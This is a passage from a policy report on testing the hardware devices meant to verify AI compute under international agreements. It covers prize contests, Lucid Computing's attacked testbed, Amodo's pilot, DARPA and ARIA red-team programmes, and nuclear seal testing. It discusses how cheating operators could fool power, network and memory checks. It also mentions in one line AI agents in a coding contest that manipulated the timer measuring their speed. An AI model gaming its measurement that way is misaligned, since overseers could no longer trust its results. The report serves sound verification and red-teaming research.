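where *U* is the prize, *K* is the cost of preparing the attack and *d* is the chance that the device detects it. With a preparation cost of $30,000, the prize must exceed $75,000 when the device catches 60 per cent of cheats, $600,000 when it catches 95 per cent and $3 million when it catches 99 per cent. For comparison, Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for a contest in attacking AI models, where nobody has to tamper with a cluster.

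If the prize stayed fixed, teams would stop attacking once the device became fairly good, and the organisers could not tell whether the device was strong or the prize was too small. They could avoid this by paying the attackers' costs in advance, which brings *K* close to zero, or by drawing lots to decide which teams must cheat in a given round.

Teams might also exploit the prize rules. A could cheat clumsily and let B expose it in return for half of B's $50,000. Fining A at least $50,000 when its cheating is exposed would remove that profit, but B could still agree to overlook cheating in return for a share of A's $100,000. Having several teams watch each cluster would make such a bargain harder to keep. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes cheating in another contest, to write fast code for AI chips, where some methods manipulated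 the timer that measured the speed.

### Detection and false alarms in play

A well-run contest would provide evidence that the existing studies lack, because the people disguising the work would benefit if the detector failed. It would also run on a larger scale. Gargiulo and Kulp collected 680 recordings of disguised work, and Rahman and Tajdari's experiments totalled about 117 chip-hours, which a 700-chip cluster would complete in ten minutes.

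The contest could also test a detector over realistic periods. Kimpson points out that earlier studies used recordings of a minute or less, but a verifier may watch a chip for hours, and cheating may start and finish in the middle of declared work. Only a continuous recording can show whether the detector would catch this. Rounds should probably last days or weeks, so that teams can wait for a repair, a power cut or a tired operator before they cheat.

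False alarms would matter more in a long round on a whole cluster. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours on a single chip. One event is too few to estimate a rate, but if that rate held for each of 700 chips, the verifier would get about 80 false alarms an hour. The team would have to combine the readings or raise the threshold for an alarm, and either could let more cheats through. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the runs that were not training. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to tolerate more false alarms than a cloud company would. In a contest, the reward and the fine would determine how many false alarms were worth tolerating, and the teams' accusations would show which alarms they trusted.

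### Attacks the prizes would miss

The proposed prizes reward teams for cheating and for catching cheats, but not for using a verification device to steal another team's secrets. A device that leaked a model's weights could therefore win the contest, although no state should install it. The organisers could fix this fairly cheaply by planting a secret file on each cluster and paying any team that extracted it through the devices.

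Other gaps would be harder to close. Fist and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" for a mock competition to match what the most capable states would do against a real agreement. Contest teams have modest budgets and a closing date, so a device's success against them is weak evidence of how it would fare against a government.

The teams would also receive finished chips, so they could not bribe a designer or alter a production line. A contest can simulate part of that threat. CSAW, a cybersecurity competition, lists as one possible challenge planting a malicious circuit in an open-source hardware design so that detection tools miss it. But contestants who change a design do not need accomplices in a factory or have to falsify its records. The organisers would also know where every cluster was, so the teams could not practise the simplest way to cheat, which is to build an undeclared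 data centre.

Some participants may find a flaw and keep quiet about it. A company might save it for a later round, and a national institute might pass it to its country's intelligence agency, which could value it at far more than any prize. Fist and colleagues set no disclosure rule for the grand challenge. The organisers could withhold payment until the winner explains the attack to the judges, but a team could still hide its best attack by never using it in the contest.

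### A verifiable data centre for intelligence agencies to attack

Besides the contest, Fist and colleagues recommend that the consortium coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, where engineers would combine the components into a single working system. They expect this to take a series of pilot projects. The data centre would test whether the whole system can run the most advanced AI work at an acceptable cost, which a contest between small clusters might not reveal.

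US intelligence agencies and other "top-tier operators" would then look for ways to evade the checks. This is the closest thing in the report to a readiness test, since the most capable attackers would be trying to defeat a complete installation. But Fist and colleagues don't define what would count as passing.

Fist and colleagues credit Lucid Computing and others with developing the idea of the grand challenge. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid, a 15-person start-up, closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November. Its commercial product provides evidence of where an AI model runs, so the size of the round is a poor guide to a contest's budget. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a separate testbed the company is building, where it will supply the devices and an independent red team will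 attack them.

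## Lucid Computing's testbed: an outside team attacks 16 H100 chips

Lucid Computing is setting up its testbed inside a government-funded European research institute, which it does not name. The institute runs computing clusters for domestic users and has agreed to host verification equipment in the path of those users' work. Lucid is starting with two servers that hold eight Nvidia H100s each. The 16 chips would cost $480,000 at the RAND paper's price of $30,000 a chip. The trial is much smaller than a contest whose clusters might hold 700 chips each, but unlike the contest, it already has a host, an attack team and a list of targets to meet.

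Each test cycle starts with a claim an operator might have to prove, such as that a cluster ran only inference during a reporting period. The claim determines which devices Lucid combines, what evidence leaves the building and what the red team tries to falsify. Lucid calls the result an "attacked pilot", meaning a complete system that outsiders have attacked while it ran on working machines, with public results. Baker and colleagues listed pilots and red-teaming as separate steps, but Lucid uses one installation for both.

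Using working machines makes the test more realistic. Much of the research on power signals took place under controlled conditions. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, for example, used recordings from a single-chip set-up. On a live cluster, attackers can hide their activity among repairs, software updates and the unpredictable jobs of ordinary users.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

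The first claim is about where the computing happens. A control module in each server starts up before the main processor, checks the firmware of the server's components and gives the server an identity rooted in hardware. Auditors can then check that the machine with this identity is where it should be.

The second claim is about how the operator uses the chips. A signed manifest lists the declared jobs, and the devices gather measurements to compare with it. The control module signs the server's power readings. A programmable network card and a second device that limits traffic observe the data going in and out, but record only measurements, not the contents. They also route inference requests at random, presumably to stop the operator from choosing which machine handles each request.

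The third claim is about which model the chips have loaded. For this, Lucid relies on attestations from the confidential-computing features of both the main processors and the AI chips.

A separate computer inside the cluster, the Assurance Node, compares all this evidence with the manifest and the agreed rules, then issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so altering an old receipt breaks the chain. An outsider should be able to use the receipts to check the agreed facts without seeing the model's weights, its training data or the customers' data.

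Lucid describes the design as overlapping layers meant to survive the breach of any one of them, but the layers share some parts. The control module supplies both the identity behind the location claim and the signature on the power readings, so an attacker who took it over could undermine both claims. The Assurance Node may be a more valuable target, because it writes the receipt. A signature on a power reading also proves only which module sent it. If someone has tampered with the sensor, the module will still sign the false reading.

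### Who builds and who attacks

Lucid builds and repairs the system. The host institute writes the attack plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid and the institute agree on the rules for publication before the first attack, and the results are published whether or not the attacks succeed.

An outside team attacks this testbed, whereas the researchers in the detector studies attacked their own work. The institute has also promised in advance to publish failures, so it has less room than a team in the proposed prize contest to keep a flaw for later. An attacker could still leave a discovery out of the report.

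The outside team will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic, overload the devices and physically tamper with them. The plan also covers side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through signals such as power draw or timing. The trial should therefore produce some evidence about confidentiality, which the contest's prizes would not reward.

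The institute operates the servers, so it is well placed to imitate a cheating operator. It can give the attackers keys to the room, the maintenance schedule and administrator access. But it also has users to serve, and it may hesitate to approve an attack that takes a server out of use for weeks. Destroying one H100 would remove a sixteenth of the testbed. The most invasive attacks would be easier to approve on spare machines, but Lucid does not mention any.

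It doesn't give the attackers' budget or the length of a test cycle either, so if an attack failed, readers would know little about how hard the attackers had tried. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a British hardware firm in the same field, describes the red team as government-funded. That funding makes the attackers financially independent of Lucid, but it doesn't show that they are as capable as a hostile state.

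### The acceptance targets as pass marks

Lucid has set four acceptance targets. The system must estimate computing from power use with at most 10 per cent error against H100 benchmarks. It must detect unauthorised changes in the chips' location and network traffic above approved thresholds. Lucid must also fix every flaw found in the test cycle that ranks as High or Critical in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Few projects in this field state any targets before the attack, and doing so makes a bad result harder to explain away. But all four targets would need tightening to serve as pass marks for a readiness gate.

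Only the power target is numerical. An estimator could meet it on benchmarks run honestly and still miss hidden work, as even a perfect meter did in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's analysis.

It also matters whether the errors cancel out. Suppose that each chip's estimate is typically wrong by 10 per cent, in a random direction. The error in the total for *n* chips is then about

10% ÷ √*n*

which is 2.5 per cent for 16 chips and 0.03 per cent for 100,000. A cheating prover would try to push every estimate the same way, and the total would then be wrong by the full 10 per cent. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, that is the output of 10,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed of roughly 990 trillion operations a second, those chips would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about a month. The institute could make the target much more informative by measuring the error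 during an attack and applying the limit to the worst result.

Lucid's location target specifies no detection rate, minimum distance or deadline, so detecting a single move would satisfy it as worded. A treaty body would also want to know how many moves went undetected, and whether the alarm came within minutes or at the next audit. The target refers to the chips, but the control module identifies the server, so the attackers should try moving a chip without its server.

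The traffic target depends almost entirely on where the parties set the threshold. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief could send out a terabyte of data in less than 12 days without exceeding it, even with a meter that worked perfectly. A red team should therefore report how much damage an attacker can do below the threshold, as well as whether the system detects when someone crosses it.

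Neither of these detection targets limits false alarms. A system that flagged every repair as a theft and every period of heavy use as a violation would meet both. The institute can count false alarms during live work, and it should.

The repair target is easiest to meet if the attackers find little. If one team spends a week on the system and finds nothing, the system passes. If another team spends a year on the same system and finds 20 serious flaws, of which Lucid repairs 19, the system fails, although it is safer than it was after the first team's visit. The number of repairs means little unless the institute also publishes how much effort went into the search and lets the attackers try again after the repairs.

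Lucid may also be unable to repair some flaws. If the attackers found one in the H100's circuits, Lucid could only work around it or wait for Nvidia's next chip. Other weaknesses, such as a way to disguise training so that the power readings look normal, would never appear in a catalogue of vulnerabilities, so the system could meet the repair target with them still in place.

The third claim, about which model is running, has no target of its own, so a forged attestation would count only as a flaw to repair. Confidentiality has no target either, even though the red team will attack it. Lucid promises side channels will be "bounded and measured, not eliminated", but does not say how large a leak would be acceptable. A prover would probably ask about this limit first when deciding whether to let the device near its best model.

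As of early December 2026, Lucid does not appear to have published any attack results. If the 18-month project began in the second half of 2026, it would end in the first half of 2028.

### From two servers to a treaty

Lucid acknowledges that the testbed is far from its eventual purpose, writing that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The testbed has 16 chips in two servers, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to extend the design to 100,000 chips. Lucid expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices in the data path and making sure each one is properly installed.

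The arithmetic supports that view. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips need 12,500 servers, each with its own control module and network equipment. An inspector can take apart the testbed's two servers and examine everything, but would have to sample the larger cluster. If a prover had tampered with 100 of the 12,500 servers, the inspector would need a random sample of about 370 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and would still have to recognise the tampering on sight. The red team could usefully measure inspectors' ability to do this on the small testbed, by tampering with a device and asking a trained inspector to find it.

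Nor can the system report on undeclared chips, a gap that Lucid notes exists in any governance regime.

If the architecture withstands the attacks, Lucid would conclude only that it is ready for the next stage of engineering, as a reference design that engineers can scale up. That seems about right for a test on two servers. If the architecture fails, other builders can learn from the published failures what to fix.

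Some of the project's outputs should be useful even if the devices fail. Lucid plans to release its manifest and receipt formats, installation instructions and an open-source architecture, along with the attack methods and publication rules the institute used. Another country could then repeat the trial with its own attackers, and a government that distrusts a European institute's verdict might accept the same result from its own laboratory.

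### Amodo's review of the field

Lucid wants to move important parts of verification technology from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed" within the 18 months. The first two labels come from a status review by Amodo, which graded the engineering work needed for the verification scheme in a scenario called "Plan A". The scheme relies on network taps and recomputation. In Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario in *AI 2040*, stresses that it is a recommendation and not a prediction.

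*Fides*, an open-source software project that builds on the review, lists 17 areas of work. By its count, Amodo graded four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. Those grades add up to 18, so at least one number must be wrong, but the general picture is that fewer than a quarter of the areas were active.

The work on algorithms was the most advanced. According to Lucid's summary of the same review, almost everything needed to turn an algorithm into a working installation lagged behind. The security of the recomputation servers, tap installation, physical security and the reporting of results were not on track. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

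Despite that grade, *Fides* includes attack tests of its own, against simplified copies of two published methods for checking inference. Its demonstration simulates a device that slips a training step into each period of declared inference. A random check catches the cheat about 46 per cent of the time in one period and more than 99.7 per cent of the time over ten. But the records are synthetic, and according to the project's documentation, none of the tests attacks the real systems. Six of the 17 areas are entirely physical, so no software project could test them.

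At least one other design was still only on paper. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a first high-level architecture and invites readers to find faults in it, so that "red-teaming on the drawing board" can happen before anyone tries it in a laboratory. This kind of review takes little effort and can remove obvious errors, so most designs should probably go through it before an attack team spends time on them.

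The field's size helps explain the grades. In August 2026, tomsmilton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide worked full-time on the technology and that total spending on it had been less than £15 million. The writer runs Amodo and admits to promoting its interests, so the estimate deserves some caution. That headcount is lower than the "barely 50 people" in the Institute for Progress report, perhaps because it includes only full-time engineers. Either figure is small enough that a serious attack team could easily outnumber the people who built its target.

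Lucid could meet its 18-month goal with a system that failed every test, because a part counts as "red teamed" once a competent team has attacked it. Meeting the goal would still be worthwhile because the field has so little evidence from attacks, but a government should not take "red teamed" to mean that the system passed.

### Amodo's recomputation pilot

Amodo is building its own pilot in Sheffield on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Network taps record the traffic, and a method called DiFR recomputes samples of the declared inference. The recomputation uses the same random seed as the original run, so if the operator is honest, the model should choose almost exactly the same words. DiFR has to tolerate small differences because the same calculation can round differently on different hardware, and an attacker would try to hide within that tolerance.

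The firm has published bench tests of two supporting parts. The tests measure speed, not resistance to attack, but they give some idea of where a red team might begin.

The tap has to fingerprint every packet of data without falling behind. In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with 32 processor cores kept up with a link carrying 400 gigabits a second when the packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 512 bytes or smaller. At the smallest size, a full link carries about 595 million packets a second, more than Amodo's test equipment could generate. Amodo considers the larger packets realistic, but a cheating prover could send small ones. The newest links are also up to four times as fast, and this version of the tap would need a server for every link.

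The other part is a memory wipe, which is meant to show that the prover has no hidden data or programs left on a machine. The machine fills its memory with values calculated from a seed that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows so little time that the machine must have stored them. A cheat who kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing values before the deadline. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* expresses the condition for security as

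*r* × *t* < *γ*

where *r* is the number of calculations the cheat can do per second, *t* is the time allowed and *γ* is the smallest number of calculations needed to recover a missing value. On the tested processor, *r* was 40.9 million and Amodo assumed a *t* of one millisecond, which gives 40,900. It set *γ* at 65,536.

The margin is therefore a factor of 1.6, so a prover whose hardware did these calculations 1.6 times as fast would have time to cheat. Amodo regards a millisecond as a generous allowance, and a shorter deadline would widen the margin. Still, the condition depends on knowing the fastest hardware a cheating prover could use, and a well-funded red team would look for something faster than the processor Amodo tested.

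Slow wiping is also a problem for honest operators. Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks, but over 24 hours with them. A prover would object to losing a day's work at each check, but if the verifier agreed to skip the disks, a cheating prover could store data there. Amodo corrected these estimates after finding, without any attack on hardware, that its original calculation left out part of the requirement that the stored values be hard to recalculate.

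Nobody has yet agreed to attack the complete pilot. tomsmilton proposes that the UK's AI Security Institute review it and, as a "stretch goal", try to disguise training and inference from its AI components. That trial would not test the taps or the memory wiping, which may have some of the weaknesses. tomsmilton also argues that early development should be public but that red-teaming needs people with experience of attack and defence at the level of a national government. Lucid's institute may or may not have such people. Intelligence and defence agencies do, and some already pay for trials of secure hardware.

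## Government attack trials at DARPA and ARIA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two large attack trials on hardened prototypes. In the 2010s a professional red team tried to hijack vehicles including a drone and a helicopter, and in 2020 hundreds of outsiders attacked experimental processors over the internet. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a third programme in September 2026. None of the three was designed to test AI verification devices, but their organisers had to decide how long the attackers would have and what they would know at the start, and two of the programmes have published results.

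### FETT: attacking processors in the cloud

The 2020 trial was a bug bounty named Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). Its targets came from a research programme called System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH). Most large programs contain mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and developers usually fix each one after someone finds it. The SSITH teams wanted processors that would block whole classes of attack even if the software running on them still contained such mistakes. One such class is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can change what the program does. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, the programme aimed to stop seven major types of attack.

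In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, one of the contest's leading attackers describes the designs that four teams offered. Lockheed Martin added a second processor that monitored for abnormal behaviour. MIT's Sanctum ran sensitive programs in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system could not access, which is roughly what confidential computing offers. CHERI, from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, attached limits to memory addresses so that a program could not access memory beyond its own data. The University of Michigan's Morpheus kept changing its encryption so that anything an attacker learned would soon be out of date.

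DARPA recruited the attackers through Synack, a security company with a community of vetted researchers (DARPA, 2020). Newcomers could join through a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to solve security puzzles. The attacker who wrote the Synack account completed a contest in June 2020 and had access to the processors by August. DARPA offered cash for successful attacks.

The design teams had not yet manufactured any chips, so they loaded their designs onto FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, in Amazon's cloud. The attackers connected remotely. Each system came with a full set of software, including applications with deliberate vulnerabilities that an attacker could have exploited on an ordinary processor.

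DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the attack between July and October 2020. They found ten valid flaws, seven rated critical and three rated high on the standard severity scale. Lucid has promised to repair flaws of both grades in its own trial. The builders repaired four of the ten during the contest, and the attackers confirmed that the repairs worked, though DARPA's website for the contest lists three verified repairs. DARPA expected the builders to deal with the rest in the programme's next phase or outside the funded work.

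Thirteen thousand hours is about six and a half years of work for one person, but it averages only 22 hours for each researcher, less than a normal working week. The successes were also very unevenly spread. The Synack account describes four flaws in Sanctum and two ways past CHERI's protections, all found by its author. If DARPA counted them in the same way, one person was responsible for six of the ten. If that person had not taken part in the summer of 2020, the processors might have looked considerably stronger. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of the effort put into an attack trial, and organisers would learn more by recording how long the successful attackers spent and what experience they had.

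Most of DARPA's bug reports came from an open challenge to write any vulnerable program that an attacker could exploit despite the security claimed for the processor, rather than from its ready-made faulty applications. A trial of a verification device could likewise let attackers run any workload they liked and pay them whenever the device's report was wrong. This should find more errors than a fixed list of disguised workloads would.

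Most of the critical flaws arose where the new hardware met its firmware and the operating system. The Synack account fits this pattern. Its author got past Sanctum through the firmware that managed the enclaves, and past CHERI through a standard software library and the operating system. Verification systems such as Lucid's testbed have many such interfaces, so testing each part separately would miss flaws in how they interact.

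FETT would have been too loose as a readiness test. DARPA mentions no pass mark, and the programme moved into its final phase with at least six flaws still open. The manager, Keith Rebello, had expected the attackers to find some flaws because "virtually no system is unhackable", and he judged the defences quite effective against common attacks. That approach is sensible for research, but a verifier deciding whether to rely on a device would need a standard fixed in advance.

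The timing was better, because DARPA held the attack before the final phase, in which the teams were to manufacture a chip. They could still correct a flaw by changing a design file. The RAND paper recommends this order, and FETT is evidence that a trial can fit into it without much delay, since the attack itself took about three months.

### What a remote trial leaves untested

A FETT attacker could send programs to a processor and examine the output. The owner of a verification device can do this too, but also has physical access to the device. The owner can measure its power draw for traces of a secret key, disturb its power supply until it makes errors, or open the package and alter the circuits. None of these attacks requires a software flaw, so a device could pass a trial like FETT with no flaws found and still lose its key to a well-equipped laboratory.

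DARPA left out physical attacks deliberately, because SSITH dealt only with hardware weaknesses that attackers exploit through software. Letting the attackers into Amazon's data centre would have revealed little about the finished chip's physical weaknesses. An FPGA imitating a processor does the same calculations as the finished chip, but it draws power differently, gives off different signals and has no enclosure to break into. Physical weaknesses depend on how the device is manufactured, so a trial can find them only once at least a small batch exists.

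Red teams can attack some parts of a verification system fairly well remotely. The firmware of a guarantee processor, the programs that check attestations and the software on Lucid's Assurance Node would behave much the same in the cloud as in a treaty installation. Attackers need physical access to test the enclosure, the clamp of a power probe or the cable into a network tap.

Remote access makes a large crowd affordable. DARPA counted more than 980 processors in the contest, presumably mostly copies of the four designs, and a copy in the cloud costs only the rent. Giving each of the 580 researchers one Nvidia H100 to take apart would cost $17.4 million at the RAND paper's price, and many physical attacks destroy the sample. It seems best to start with the remote crowd, then give a few real devices to a small laboratory team after the builders fix the software.

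The laboratory's results might then show that the software needs testing again. Someone who takes one device apart may recover secret firmware or a key that works on other devices, and could use either to attack thousands of them remotely. So after a serious physical break, the device should go back to the crowd as well as to its designers.

The crowd stage could start from FETT's testing platform. The company Galois built it, and DARPA (2021) released it as open source so that other developers could evaluate their own secure hardware. The open-source guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne want would be an obvious candidate for testing on it.

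### HACMS: a drone and a helicopter

DARPA's earlier programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), instead defended systems with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a written specification. Unlike an ordinary test, which tries only some inputs, a proof can cover every input, and a computer can check each step.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the programme's vehicles before and after the researchers rebuilt the software. The vehicles included a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The red team always had the source code and design documents, and had six weeks for each round.

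| Round | Target | Starting access | Result after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | All the programme's original vehicles | Vehicles, documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| End of first phase | Rebuilt quadcopter | Documents and source code, with wireless attacks only | No successful attack |
| End of second phase | Rebuilt quadcopter and helicopter | The same, plus administrator control of one section of an onboard computer | No remote break-in and no escape from that section |

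In the first round, the red team took control of the quadcopter in mid-flight and locked out its operator. The researchers then spent 16 months replacing most of the software and wrote about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the new quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authenticated sender. In the second round, the red team could not break into the quadcopter.

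The first two rounds support the redesign as a whole, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, probably because its manufacturer cared more about making sure that somebody could always control it. Ordinary authentication might have stopped the mid-flight takeover, even without proofs. The rebuilt quadcopter also ran on a different chip and lacked a few of the old functions.

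The third round is better evidence for them. By then the quadcopter had one computer to keep it flying and another to handle communications and flight plans. The researchers had divided the second computer into two sections using seL4, a small operating-system core proved to keep such sections apart. One section ran the proved, security-critical software, including the code for communicating with the ground station. The other ran ordinary, unproved camera software, and the red team started with full administrator rights there. It destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight but could not affect the flying. In a separate flight test, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled with the new code.

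An attacker who starts with administrator rights is in much the same position as a prover, who owns the server that holds the verification device and can install any software on it. Organisers of a trial could therefore give the red team complete control of the host machine on the first day and test only whether the team can change the device's report or read its secrets. The attackers would then spend no time breaking into a machine that a cheating prover would already own.

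HACMS had some of the same gaps as FETT. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out attacks that required physical access. Fisher and colleagues justify excluding physical attacks on the grounds that a remote attacker can strike many vehicles at once over a wide area, while a physical attack on the same scale takes far more resources. This argument is sound for drones, which an enemy rarely gets to handle, but much weaker for verification devices, because the prover already has all of them, in a small number of buildings, along with the technicians who maintain them.

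The final phase did a little to address that problem. In a demonstration, the helicopter stayed within its permitted area even when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software and when a camera arrived with such software installed. Both attacks are realistic threats to a data centre. But the researchers chose them for the demonstration, so the result is weaker evidence than six weeks of unrestricted attacks by the red team would have provided.

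Fisher and colleagues do not give the red team's size or budget, so six weeks is the only measure of its effort. Their account also comes partly from inside DARPA, which had an interest in the programme's success. The same conditions in each round partly make up for this. A red team that finds nothing may simply be weak, but this one had already broken into every vehicle when given the same amount of time. Organisers of a verification device trial could include a similar check by having the red team first attack an unhardened version, or one with a few planted flaws.

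### Why a proof does not replace an attack

A proof would be especially valuable in a treaty because a government can check a published proof on its own computers without trusting whoever wrote it, whereas it has to trust a red team to believe the team's verdict. Rival states could each run their own checker on the proof for the same guarantee processor's software, so neither would have to rely on the other's word that the proof is valid.

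However, they would have agreed only that the software matches its specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals that launched the British programme, gives three reasons for paying a red team to attack software that already comes with proofs. The specification may be incomplete, the threat model (the list of attacks that the designers considered) may omit real ones, and the parts assumed rather than proved to be correct may fail in use.

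The specification for a device that verifies an AI treaty could be incomplete. Suppose a guarantee processor comes with a proof that it never certifies a training run of more than 10^25 operations. A prover trains a model for 9 × 10^24 operations, saves it, and continues training in what the device counts as a new run. The software meets its specification, but the model's total training exceeds the limit. A cheater would probably find this gap quickly, but a proof checker would not detect it because it only tests whether the software meets the specification.

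ARIA's call openly acknowledges this kind of gap in one of its examples of a system worth building. The system would send everything an AI model produces through a series of safety checks, and the proof would establish that no output can bypass the checks, but not that they recognise harmful outputs. Similarly, a network tap could carry a proof that it fingerprints every message it receives, but the proof would not rule out a second cable that goes around the tap.

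Trusted parts have already failed. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a processor, and its author proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that a tool that tests compilers with random programs had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in an opening stage that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the tool found no mistranslations in the proved part of the kind it found in every other compiler it tested.

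That is a strong result for the proof, and it also suggests where a red team should look. A good proof lists its assumptions, and a red team can try to attack each one. ARIA expects its red team to work this way. In its call, ARIA asks applicants how they would assess systems in which ordinary bugs matter less than gaps in the specification, misplaced trust and deployment mistakes. In a blog post on formal methods, the Computing Community Consortium similarly says that reviewers of such systems have much less code to examine for security problems, but that a mistake in the remaining code can still be serious.

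Proving software correct is rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code. Its designers spent two person-years writing it, 11 proving it correct and another nine on the tools. Fisher and colleagues advise researchers to write the software and its proof together, because existing code is harder to prove correct, and to prove only the parts on which the security of the rest depends. Most verification devices are still at the design stage, so their builders could follow both pieces of advice.

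Speed may be a greater difficulty for devices that sit in the path of a data centre's traffic. On the operation that matters most for its performance, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel without a proof. An extra 10 per cent is tolerable in a helicopter, but it could cause a network tap that already struggles to keep up with small packets to miss some messages.

### ARIA: one week of attack in every eight

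ARIA thinks that AI can make proofs cheap enough for everyday security software, and it has offered £20 million to test this. The work is technically related to HACMS, and Kathleen Fisher, who co-wrote the account of that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's May 2026 call proposed to fund three to six teams of builders, known as blue teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. A single independent red team would receive about £2 million to £3 million to attack everything they built.

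The work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks writing a piece of software and proving its security properties, the red team attacks it for one week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. The first cycle was due to begin on 1 September 2026, and the programme ends in November 2027.

The red team can watch the builders' work throughout the six weeks, so it should have a plan when the attack begins. This access makes a failed attack more informative, because the failure can't be blamed on missing documents. However, a team that follows a project this closely may come to share the builders' assumptions. ARIA tries to limit this risk by barring any organisation from both building and attacking, and by rejecting applicants who see the red-team role mainly as giving advice.

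It also pays for a service, in instalments tied to the cycles, whereas FETT offered rewards for successful attacks. The red team has to report what it tried and the result of each attempt, and supply working copies of any successful attack. A bounty hunter has little reason to write up failed attempts. For a treaty body, the record of failures could be the most useful part of a trial, since it would show which parts of a device skilled people had attacked without success and which they had not tried to attack.

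The red team's budget is small compared with the builders'. The programme can fit at most eight cycles, so a builder team with £2.5 million to £3.5 million can spend about £310,000 to £440,000 in each. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency is now funding eight cybersecurity projects. If the red team attacked all eight in every cycle, it would carry out 64 attacks with roughly £30,000 to £50,000 for each, about a tenth of what a builder team can spend per cycle. In its call, ARIA expected the red team to handle three to five teams at a time. Unless its budget has grown, the red team will have to spend less on each attack or skip some systems in some cycles.

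ARIA's one-week attack is also short. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each round, although ARIA's team will have done much of its preparation before the attack begins and must use AI to speed up the work. The greater weakness is that the builders are supposed to choose a new target after each cycle. They may build on the old one, but the timetable does not include a week for attacking a repaired system again. This suits a programme meant to find out how much AI-assisted proof can achieve. For a device intended for use under a treaty, the organisers should keep the same target and repeat the attack until the repairs hold.

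The eight funded projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed only the builders' track as open, which suggests the agency had already chosen its red team. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October as the next cut-off for builders' proposals.

The first week of attacks was scheduled for mid-October. As of early December 2026, ARIA does not appear to have published any results from it. The call does not set a pass mark. Performance under attack is one of nine factors ARIA will consider when judging a project, along with others such as the precision of the specification and the prospects for adoption.

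Some of the software could eventually be used in verification devices. The call covers work on attestation chains and on protecting the weights of AI models while they run, and a treaty device would need both. Builders must publish their specifications and proofs, so a government considering such a component could inspect them itself.

The programme will not test how well that component resists attack by an owner with physical access to it. ARIA limits its threat model to attacks made by "sending bits through wires", and a footnote to the call excludes physical side channels, supply-chain compromise, misconfigured systems and the manipulation of staff. ARIA describes these threats as real and consequential, but argues that defenders will have more time for them once the software is secure. A state that wanted to cheat on an AI treaty could well begin with the excluded attacks.

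None of the three programmes asked its red team to open a sealed box and close it again without leaving a trace. Nuclear inspectors depend on seals that must withstand this kind of tampering, often for months at a time in a building the inspected state controls.

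## Nuclear safeguards: testing seals and inspection equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its seals and cameras stay in the inspected state's plants after the inspectors leave, much as a verification device would stay in a data centre. Nuclear inspection is therefore the closest precedent for testing such a device.

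Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, called treaty monitoring a "backwards security problem" because the suspected cheat owns the building and has a nation's resources. When a country guards its own nuclear material, it owns the building and the thieves have limited means. Johnston and colleagues complained that governments often used the same technology, experts and strategies for both.

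### The Los Alamos seal studies

From 1992, Roger Johnston led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The team was in effect a red team for seals. Seals are meant to reveal tampering rather than prevent it, so the team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could, without being detected, remove it and then put it back or replace it with a counterfeit.

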